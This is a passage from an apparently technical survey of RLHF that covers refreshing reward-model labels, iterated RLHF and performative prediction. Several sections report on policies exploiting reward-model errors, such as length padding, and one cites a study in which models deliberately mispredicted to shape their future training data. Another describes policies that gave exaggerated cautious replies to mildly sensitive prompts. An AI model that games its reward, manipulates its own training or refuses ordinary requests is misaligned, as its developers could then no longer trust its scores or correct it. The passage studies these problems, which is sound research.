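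Real training stops short of these ideal solutions, so moving the reference may help in other ways. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that resetting it during training produced policies whose responses the reward model judged more accurately. They attribute this to resets favouring flat regions, where similar responses get similar scores. If true quality changes smoothly, a large jump in score between two similar responses must be an error. Directly penalizing the size of the policy's gradient serves the same purpose, and gave better results than a KL penalty across their experiments. Their theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward model is wrong. Padding may well lead to one, since a slightly longer answer gets only a slightly higher score.

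Moving the reference policy is best justified when the reward model also changes. OCRM refits its reward model before each move, but uses only old labels. Each move is safe only to the extent that the refitted model is accurate on responses near the new reference, and the most direct way to improve that accuracy is to label those responses.

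## Labelling the current policy's outputs

All the methods so far make do with comparisons that raters made before optimization began. Developers who can pay for new ones can pause training, show raters what the policy writes now, and refit the reward model. One such refresh goes as follows:

1. Choose prompts from the training distribution and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
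2. Ask raters which response in each pair is better, under the same instructions as before.
3. Refit the reward model to the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Resume reinforcement learning against the refitted reward model.

The responses in the new comparisons come from the same distribution as those the reward model has to score, so every density ratio is 1. An unweighted average of the loss over these comparisons estimates the same quantity that importance weighting estimates from old data, and 1,000 comparisons give an effective sample size of 1,000. In Tang and colleagues' bound, $C$ is 1, so the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is no larger than its root-mean-square error on the new data.

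Suppose developers refresh the data in the three-answer example when the policy has reached the $\beta=1$ mix, with 15% padded answers. About 276 of 1,000 fresh pairs contain a padded answer, compared with about 20 of 1,000 old ones. Both answers are padded in 22 of the 276. In the other 254, raters reject the padded answer about three-quarters of the time. A reward model with a separate score for each type can then estimate the padded score from the 1,000 fresh pairs with a standard error of 0.15 points. With 1,000 old pairs the standard error would be 0.52, and matching the fresh pairs would take about 12,000 old ones. Training against the correct scores at $\beta=1$ gives a true reward of 0.21, compared with 0.03 before the refresh.

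A refresh helps less when the reward model is misspecified. The length-only model would get a negative coefficient on length, as it did with reweighting, and would still undervalue thorough answers. New labels also can't correct mistakes that raters make about the new responses.

Developers can keep the old comparisons. If half of the combined pairs are fresh, no pair can be more than twice as common among the policy's pairs as it is in the data. But the density ratio starts growing again with the next policy update. If the policy moved from the $\beta=1$ mix to the $\beta=0.5$ mix, $C$ would be 1.9 relative to the fresh data and 7.2 relative to the original data.

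### Which responses to pair

Raters can compare two new answers, or a new answer with an old one. At $\beta=1$, pairing two new answers gives 254 comparisons of a padded answer with an unpadded one per 1,000 pairs, while pairing new with old gives 156. At $\beta=0.5$, when 72% of the policy's answers are padded, the numbers are 403 and 716. Pairing two new answers is better as long as padded answers make up less than half of the policy's output. Above half, both new answers are often padded, and the rater's choice between them doesn't show whether padding is better than an ordinary answer. If the policy gave only padded answers, pairing two new ones would never produce the comparison that developers need.

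This matters in practice because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worried that this would limit the new data they collected, so they let raters talk to several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different points in training. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers similarly drew the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Ziegler and colleagues mostly asked raters to choose among four responses from the current policy, but they also continually collected evaluation questions with two responses from the current policy and two from the original one, which they could reuse to train the reward model.

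In a conversation, the raters' choices also affect which responses they see next. Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke harmful behaviour and pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so these conversations became more harmful as they continued. After the first turn, the data contained little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. During reinforcement learning, the policy's harmlessness scores rose into a high range where there was little comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. Many policies began to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and suggested that raters pick the best reply in future.

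Another option is to label the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They call disagreement a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating how much each label would improve the result. Selecting pairs by disagreement also brings back some of the mismatch that fresh data remove, because the chosen pairs are no longer a random sample of the policy's outputs. Like the ensembles in the last section, this method misses errors that all the models share.

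### The parallel with imitation learning

Robotics researchers had already studied a similar problem. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert, for example by steering a car as a human driver did in recordings. The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. If the program makes a mistake and drifts towards the edge of the road, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, and it is more likely to make another mistake.

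*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a program that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. The chance of a first mistake is about $T\epsilon$, and up to $T$ more can follow it. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the program could make 10 mistakes on average, compared with the 0.1 expected from its error rate on the recordings.

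Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the program drive. The expert labels each situation the program reaches with the action they would have taken. The program then retrains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. If its error rate in its own situations is $\epsilon$, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

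In RLHF, the raters take the place of the expert and the reward model takes the place of the program. The central step of the proof carries over. Let $\phi_i$ be the reward model in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\phi)$ be the expected loss of reward model $\phi$ on comparisons from the policy that was trained against $\phi_i$. A "no-regret" method of refitting guarantees that

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\phi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\phi}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\phi) + \gamma_N,$$

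where $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. At least one of the reward models therefore predicts choices between its own policy's responses about as well as the best single reward model predicts choices across all the rounds. The inequality holds however the policy reacts to the reward model, so it covers a policy that seeks out the reward model's errors.

Refitting to all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. A linear reward model with a penalty on large weights has such a loss, but a large neural network doesn't, so the result is only suggestive for language models. The result also guarantees little if even the best single reward model is poor, as with the length-only model.

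DAgger's expert supplies the right action, whereas a rater only says which of two responses is better. If the policy has stopped giving good responses, fresh comparisons only show which of its bad responses are less bad, so the reward model still has to extrapolate to recognize a good one.

### When to collect labels, and what they cost

Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training but gradually slowed down. After twice as many training steps, they asked about half as many questions per unit of time. Ziegler and colleagues set a minimum number of labels that had to arrive before the policy's $n$th training sample:

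$$l(n) = N_0 + (N_r - N_0)\left(1 - \Big(1-\frac{n}{N_\pi}\Big)^2\right).$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N_r$ is the final number, and $N_\pi$ is two million samples. Under this rule, three-quarters of the additional labels arrive by the halfway point. Training paused whenever the raters fell behind. The researchers fitted the reward model once at the start and 19 more times during training, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far.

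Ziegler and colleagues found it difficult to label the current policy's outputs during training. Labelling, fitting and reinforcement learning all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process, and the researchers often had to switch to fixed data to find it. Quality control was also harder because the reward model might already have been trained on a careless rater's labels by the time the labelling company, Scale AI, identified that rater. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches, which meant labelling a set of responses, fitting the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then sampling the next set.

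Freezing the reward model within a batch also gives the policy a fixed target. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) makes this point when contrasting the reward model with PPO's value function. The value function has to keep changing because it predicts the current policy's average score, whereas the reward model defines the policy's objective. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because these work well when the reward changes.

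The number of training steps is a poor guide to how long a batch can last. The frozen model in *Unlocking the Critic* kept its ranking ability in stable runs, but this ability declined significantly in a run where the policy almost stopped finishing its answers. In that run, the probability that the model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one fell by about one percentage point per 100 steps. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar responses, since the frozen model had not changed. In other runs, they used the model's continuous score as the reward instead of converting it to pass or fail. One of these policies reached 29.2% on a mathematics competition, compared with 25.0% for PPO with full supervision, but every such run later declined as the policy exploited a length-related bias. Developers would probably do better to schedule a refresh when they see a warning sign, such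 as a sudden change in response length, than after a fixed number of steps.

The cost of labels depends mostly on how long raters need for each comparison. Christiano and colleagues had raters compare video clips of one or two seconds, which took three to five seconds per comparison. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run. Text takes longer to judge. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, with an average of about 800 tokens per example. If each comparison took three minutes, the total would be about 70,000 hours.

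Labels also become less informative about the ranking as the policy's responses get closer in quality. If one kind of answer wins 73% of comparisons with another, it takes about 15 comparisons to put its win rate two standard errors above 50%. At 55%, it takes about 400. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated human labelling as effective but expensive and slow.

### Evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

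The early Pong failure, in which an agent learned to prolong rallies without scoring, came from a test of when to collect labels. Christiano and colleagues used the same number of synthetic labels for each agent, 700 for simulated robots and about 5,500 for Atari games, and varied only whether they collected them at the start of training or throughout it. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be "intertwined with" reinforcement learning. But the shift was much larger than for a language model that already writes sensible answers, because these agents began by acting at random and had no KL penalty to keep them near their starting behaviour.

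Ziegler and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and human raters. They trained one policy with labels collected throughout training and another with the same number of labels on the original model's outputs. The table shows how often raters preferred the first policy.

| Task | Labels | Preferred labels from throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story positively | 5,000 | 50% |
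| Continuing a story descriptively | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarizing news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit. Both figures favour fresh labels, but the summarization results are noisy. In the same evaluation, raters preferred the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more data should help. On news articles, fresh labels also raised the average ROUGE score, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, from 25.6 to 28.7. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap could be largely noise, because results vary between training runs and repeating runs with human raters is expensive.

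In the story tasks, fresh labels made no difference even though the policies had moved away from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a KL divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive writing. They suggest that these style tasks need very little data. A reward model that can recognize a cheerful sentence from the original model can probably recognize one from the new policy too. How much fresh labels help therefore seems to depend on how well the reward model generalizes, as well as on how far the policy has moved.

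In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between good responses. To collect more of these comparisons, they gave raters the best policy available, since its responses would score highly. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process roughly every week.

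Raters clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained without the new data, but the new policies were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. They trained the first using about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. They trained the second using the same number of comparisons, split evenly among responses from early models, responses that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and responses from the weekly updated policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters, although each policy was trained only once. Two-thirds of the second dataset came from better or more varied sources, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching the policy's own outputs.

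The final reward model ranked 74% of held-out pairs from early models correctly, 70% of pairs from the selected responses, and 67% of pairs from the weekly policies. It had trained on all three kinds of data, so this decline is different from the one covariate shift predicts. Bai and colleagues explain that better responses are harder to tell apart. Meta's figures support this. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where they called one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. A developer who sees accuracy fall on fresh pairs should check how close the responses are before attributing the fall to covariate shift.

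Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the model with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on the new distribution of responses, so they gathered comparisons on the latest versions before each new round of tuning. They also kept public comparisons of other models' responses in the reward model's training data. They saw no harm from this data and thought it might help the reward model generalize and make it harder to exploit.

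*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. Meta collected new comparisons in each round and wrote harder prompts as the model improved. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons available but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense if a reward model benefits from training on many kinds of response, while DPO gains little from changing the probability of responses the policy no longer gives.

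### Fresh comparisons without a reward model

Developers who use DPO alone also have to decide whose responses to compare. Fixed datasets are easier to use and need less computing, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), but they limit the policy to learning from existing comparisons. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which training on the current policy's samples often worked better, but argues that methods for fixed data are still worth improving.

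*CroCo* (2026) compared training multilingual models on their own responses and on another model's. With preference pairs built from each model's own responses, DPO improved on the starting model in 10 of 14 settings for EuroLLM-9B and 11 of 14 for the smaller aya-3B. *CroCo* then trained EuroLLM-9B on aya-3B's responses and kept everything else the same. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points, and often stayed the same or fell slightly. The paper concludes that the source of the responses matters more than their quality, since aya-3B's responses had worked well for aya-3B. That is plausible, but a 9-billion-parameter model may also have less to learn from choices between a 3-billion-parameter model's answers.

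Some policies are closer to a public dataset than others. For 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the probabilities that a model gave to its own response and to one from the dataset. The model's own response was more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. At the lower end, the dataset's response was at least as probable about one time in six, so some of these "off-policy" comparisons involve text that the policy could easily have generated.

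Song and colleagues improved DPO by adding a KL penalty that used fresh samples but no new judgments, so better results from fresh pairs don't show that the policy learned more about what raters want. Razin and colleagues provide more direct evidence about labels, since they gained seven points in accuracy by training a reward model on the policy's own responses.

### Language models as raters

A language model can label far more responses than people can, and some recent methods use one to judge the policy's responses at every step. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a frozen copy of the initial model compares each response with the others to the same prompt, one criterion at a time. A response's reward on a criterion is the fraction of these comparisons it wins. The method introduces criteria gradually and gives half of the weight to the newest one. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model to reason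 about audio and uses the current policy as its own judge. It adds the fraction of comparisons a response wins, counting ties as half, to a separate outcome reward.

Neither method fits a reward model to the judge's choices, so neither has the usual fitting error. But the judge is a trained model, and its accuracy may change when the policy produces text unlike the judge's training data. A frozen judge can have the same problem as a frozen reward model. Letting the judge change with the policy may keep it familiar with the policy's outputs, but its standards can then change too, so it is worth keeping a separate check on the outcome.

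Win rates within a group also can't show that the whole group has got worse, because they always average 50%. If every response to a prompt is padded, the best padded one still earns a high reward. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the policy's current responses with those of a stronger teacher model to write a list of criteria. A separate model then checks each response against the list, without seeing the teacher's responses or being told which model wrote the one it is checking. This helps to preserve the covariate-shift assumption that a response gets the same label whichever model wrote it.

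Judgments of the current policy's outputs help little if they are too noisy. *RLVP* (2026) tested a policy that judged its own rule violations. When every attempt at the main task failed, a fixed rule provided an effective training signal in every run, but the policy's own judgments had no useful effect. The self-judge caught every violation that the rule caught, but it also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. A frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to the false alarms rather than to changes in the judge during training.

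People and language models can also share the labelling. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with labels from a language model and improves them over several rounds by retraining a reward model and having people label selected examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a growing set of trusted human labels to guide a language model as it labels a much larger dataset. Both approaches save human time, but the labels that people haven't checked are only as good as the language model's judgment.

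Baldo and colleagues tested whether refreshing a reward model with automatically labelled data would stop a policy from exploiting it. They had already used language models to list 20 undesirable behaviours that emerged while they trained a counselling policy. They then built about 15,000 new pairs from that policy's responses, each with a high-scoring response that showed none of these behaviours and a response to the same prompt that showed at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model. Its test-set accuracy hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

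They then trained a new policy against the new reward model. As before, its score on an independent counselling benchmark rose and then fell, while the score from the reward model kept rising. Most of the undesirable behaviours that emerged were different from the original 20. No person had judged the new pairs, and the preferred responses had to score well under the old reward model, so that model's other mistakes could carry over. The refresh covered the old policy's responses, but the new policy produced others that the data still didn't cover.

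## Repeating the cycle of labelling, fitting and optimizing

Updating the reward model once keeps it accurate only until the policy changes again, so developers often repeat the cycle several times. Researchers call this iterated RLHF.

### The algorithm and its three choices

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the general algorithm. It starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, $\pi_0$. Round $k$ goes as follows:

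1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$, and collect labels.
2. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
3. Fit a new reward model to the combined data, starting from the same pretrained model every time.
4. Combine the new reward model with the earlier ones.
5. Choose a starting policy and train it against the combined reward model to get $\pi_k$.

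Steps 2, 4 and 5 each leave developers a choice.

| What to combine | Latest round only | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest batch | All batches, or a sample from all batches that keeps the total size fixed |
| Reward models | The newest model | The mean or the lowest of all the models' scores, or one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The last round's final policy | The fine-tuned model, or a blend of the last round's starting and final policies |

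OCRM also works in rounds, but it refits to the original comparisons each time and collects no new labels.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues predicted that iterating would reduce the error from extrapolation but not the error from noise. Their reinforcement-learning curve suggests why. Suppose developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, each with a new reward model that has the same coefficients $a$ and $b$. If the distances and gains simply add up, the total gain in gold score is

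$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Iterating for $k$ rounds does not change the $a$ term and recovers $b\,d\log k$ of the loss. The second round recovers $0.69\,bd$ and the fourth only $0.29\,bd$, so the benefit of each extra round should shrink quickly.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues tested the three choices on a 410-million-parameter policy. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each round used comparisons on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for one configuration with four.

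The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta=0.0001$), so the policies moved hundreds of nats from where they started. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model kept a positive gold score even at that distance, regardless of how the researchers combined the comparisons.

Pooling all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but much of the advantage probably came from the amount of data. By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons, while the newest batch alone or a fixed-size sample from all rounds gave it 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models did poorly with so few comparisons. The fixed-size sample is the fairer test of whether old comparisons are useful in themselves, and it did only slightly better than the newest batch.

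Combining the reward models was less useful than pooling the comparisons. For reward models with 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or parameters worked about as well as using the newest model alone. For those with 160 million, taking the mean or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round, but required running every reward model during training.

The starting policy made a large difference. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized in both the first and second rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The blend improved from round to round, but seeds that had overoptimized badly didn't recover. It did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it might eventually match restarting, which discards whatever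 the policy has learned.

Gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design the researchers tried. This agrees with the prediction from Gao and colleagues' curve, although that calculation assumes that each round continues from the last. Because the models were small and the penalty was unusually weak, the ranking of the methods is more likely to apply in other settings than the distances at which they failed.

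### What the average scores hid

A reward model can have the right average score while getting individual scores badly wrong, for instance by greatly overrating a few responses and slightly underrating the rest. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of its scores with the gold model's. They rescaled both sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

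$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(s,g)].$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are two scores drawn from the reward model's set, and $g$ and $g'$ are two from the gold model's. The kernel $\kappa$ is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel.

The average scores of the two models moved closer together from round to round. Within each round, the MMD fell at first as the policy approached the responses in the reward model's training data, then rose again at high KL divergence, most steeply in the first round. This rise is expected under covariate shift, when the policy leaves the region that the latest labels cover.

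The MMD can also miss ranking errors, because it compares two sets of scores without matching them by response. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, the gold model scores them 1 and −1, and the reward model scores them −1 and 1. The MMD is zero, although the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order. The MMD is therefore best used alongside the reward model's accuracy on individual pairs.

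### Reward models that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learning algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A news recommender might drive away moderate readers, which is covariate shift, or change what its readers like, which is concept shift. In iterated RLHF, a reward model shapes the policy whose responses will train the next reward model.

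A related field, performative prediction, studies what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. Let $D(\phi)$ be the distribution of comparisons that results from optimizing a policy against reward model $\phi$. Retraining on the newest data gives

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{D(\phi_t)}\big[\text{loss}(\phi)\big].$$

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment leaves it unchanged. A stable reward model is the best available fit to the responses of the policy trained against it, so another round of labelling, fitting and optimizing would give the same result.

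Retraining doesn't always reach such a point. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it is guaranteed to converge if the loss is strongly convex with constant $\gamma$ and smooth with constant $s$, and the data changes by at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of change in the model, with $\varepsilon < \gamma/s$. Wolf and colleagues note that RLHF generally fails this last requirement, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. Retraining may still converge in that case, but it isn't guaranteed to.

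Either outcome is possible in the three-answer example. The table shows the share of padded answers at $\beta=0.5$ for the reward model that can only score length, with unlimited comparisons and the policy restarted from the reference policy in every round.

| Round | Newest comparisons only | All comparisons pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
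| Eventually | Alternates between 41% and 0.1% | 2% |

The first reward model favours length, so the policy pads more. The new comparisons contain more padded answers, and the refitted model penalizes length. The next policy hardly pads at all, so its comparisons mostly show thorough answers beating ordinary ones, and the reward model favours length more strongly than before. If each reward model is fitted only to the newest data, the true reward ends up alternating between −0.22 and 0.05. Pooling the data from all rounds damps the swings because each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the true reward settles at 0.09.

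A stronger KL penalty also stops the swings. In the tilting formula, a given change in the reward model shifts the policy in proportion to $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes the data less sensitive to changes in the reward model. In this example, retraining on only the newest data settles down if $\beta$ is above about 0.64.

Stable points aren't necessarily good. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, every stable point lies near the model with the lowest loss on the data it induces. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases where the only stable point has the highest such loss, including some where retraining converges to it. In RLHF, this loss measures only how well the reward model predicts choices between responses from its own policy. A reward model could have a low loss because the responses are easy to rank, even if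 none of them is good.

### Should the policy anticipate retraining?

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that the usual algorithm goes wrong because it optimizes the policy as if the reward model were fixed. Retraining corrects the scores of responses that the policy has exploited, but by then the policy is producing others that the reward model hasn't learned to score accurately.

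They derive the reward that a foresighted policy would maximize, which adds a term for each response's effect on the next reward model. In a simplified setting where raters give scores instead of comparisons, a practical approximation to this term is

$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_{\text{true}}(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the correction. An overrated response loses points because retraining on it would lower its score, and an underrated one gains them.

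Krueger and colleagues worry about learning algorithms that gain by changing their own future data, and would often prefer to keep such opportunities hidden from them. In one of their tests, a model could reduce its future loss by making a deliberately bad prediction now. Models did not do this under ordinary training, but often did once the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best performers. Gauthier and colleagues' exact term creates a similar opportunity, since it rewards any response that would raise the reward model's later scores, even if those scores would be wrong. Their approximation is safer because it penalizes each response for the reward model's overestimate of that response.

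The approximation requires the true reward, which developers don't have. A second, more realistic version estimates the error from the last refit, assuming that a response whose score has just fallen was overrated. Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 single-prompt rounds, with another language model as the rater. A separate judge then compared answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. The first version, which used the rater's preferences to choose responses, beat standard iterated RLHF by 440 to 256. The second won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties, which is weak evidence for a practical benefit, especially as it comes from one training run.

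### When good responses disappear from the data

Raters can't correct an error about responses that no longer appear in the data, as Casper and colleagues warned. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that standard online sampling relies only on the policy's randomness to find new responses, and optimization reduces this randomness with each round.

Suppose that after a round with many padded answers, the reward model learns to penalize length and scores thorough answers −2 instead of 1, while scoring the other two types correctly. At $\beta=0.25$, thorough answers fall from 9% of the policy's output to 0.003%, so there is a 94% chance that 1,000 new pairs contain none. If they contain none and developers keep only this newest batch, nothing in the data contradicts the error, and the next round can repeat it. The true reward stays at about 0, although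 correct scores would raise it to 0.85. The original comparisons would expose the error, because about 164 of every 1,000 compare a thorough answer with another type.

Even a corrected reward model may not help a policy that continues from this state. In the simplified model of policy gradients from the section on optimization, a response's logit grows in proportion to its current probability, so the logits of thorough answers would at first grow about 2,500 times more slowly than if the policy restarted from the reference policy. This may be why Wolf and colleagues' continued policies did so badly. They likewise attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become less varied.

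Methods without a separate reward model can also lose diversity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that favours responses with high average win rates against the sampled alternatives. When raters rank responses consistently, sampling the better ones more often can widen the probability gaps between the top ones. Repeating this with aggressive updates can make the policy collapse onto a few responses. When preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the policy can oscillate instead. Weaker updates or less reliance on the policy's own samples can prevent both collapse and oscillation.

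### Fifteen versions with human raters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta built to play fictional characters in chats with users. Each version started again from Llama 3.1, while the reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The table shows how often successive reward models agreed with human raters on comparisons from fixed conversation histories.

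| Trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward models were much less accurate on batches they hadn't trained on. In live conversations, their accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%, close to guessing. Users' conversations and the product changed between batches along with the policy, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of new responses. It does show that a reward model can become outdated within a month or two, and that adding new batches didn't make it lose its accuracy on the old ones.

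Of the eight versions that Meta released to the public, seven increased user engagement in randomized tests. The exception was version 12, with which the amount of engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model, and now aim to keep this win rate below 65% in each round. This is similar to a KL penalty, but it limits the apparent improvement instead of how far the policy moves. Engagement is a questionable standard of quality, since people may keep talking to a model that isn't good for them.

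### Whether to keep old comparisons

The argument for prioritizing recent comparisons is that a misspecified reward model has limited capacity, and old comparisons use some of it on responses that the policy no longer gives. In the three-answer example, the length-only model gets a coefficient of −0.45 when fitted only to comparisons from the $\beta=0.5$ policy. Adding an equal number of reference comparisons changes the coefficient to −0.35, which fits the current policy less well but still penalizes length.

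Adding old data to the pool dilutes the new data by a limited amount. If the pool contains $k$ equal batches, one of them from the latest policy, that policy's density ratios relative to the pool are at most $k$, so $C$ is at most $\sqrt{k}$, or 2 after four rounds. In return, the reward model trains on $k$ times as many comparisons as the latest batch provides, including comparisons of responses the policy no longer produces.

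Experiments mostly favour keeping all the earlier data. In a small simulation, Gauthier and colleagues found that training on only the latest 1, 50 or 500 samples didn't reliably prevent collapse, while training on the full history brought the policy close to the best possible outcome. As in Wolf and colleagues' study, the full history was also far larger, eventually reaching 20,000 samples. A larger reward model trained on only the latest 50 samples largely avoided collapse, which suggests that misspecification was a major cause. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models stayed accurate on old batches, but didn't compare them with models trained only on the newest batch.

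Keeping old comparisons is riskier if the raters' standards have changed. Nie and colleagues say their batches were compatible because the instructions to raters stayed mostly the same. Developers who substantially rewrite the instructions should probably relabel a sample of the old pairs before reusing them.

Recency seems to matter more for the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on recent user conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Recent prompts raised engagement per active user by 10.6% relative to old ones. These prompts include the model's own earlier replies, so they change with the policy. Developers can use recent prompts to train the policy and still fit the reward model to comparisons from every round.

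### Reward models and rubrics that evolve with the policy

Some recent methods shorten the rounds until the reward model and policy train almost together. These methods need labels quickly, and they differ mainly in where they get them. *Cooper* (2025) updates both models in the same loop on questions with known answers. A fixed rule picks a correct response from the policy's own samples, and another language model writes an incorrect one to pair with it. The rule gives the reward model new information, but the method works only for answers that a rule can check.

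*RLAnything* (2026) trains the reward model on the policy's latest attempts and rewards it when its judgment of a step agrees with an overall estimate of that step's quality. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the two models, using the updated policy's outputs to keep the reward model able to tell those outputs apart. New outputs alone aren't enough. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, repeatedly refitting only the reward model's scoring layer to the model's own rankings gave a small improvement over leaving it fixed, while adding information from the policy's hidden states gave a much larger one.

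Rubrics can become outdated too. A rubric that asks whether an answer cites a source is useless for ranking once every answer cites one. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) write new criteria during training by comparing the current policy's responses with a reference policy's. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks.

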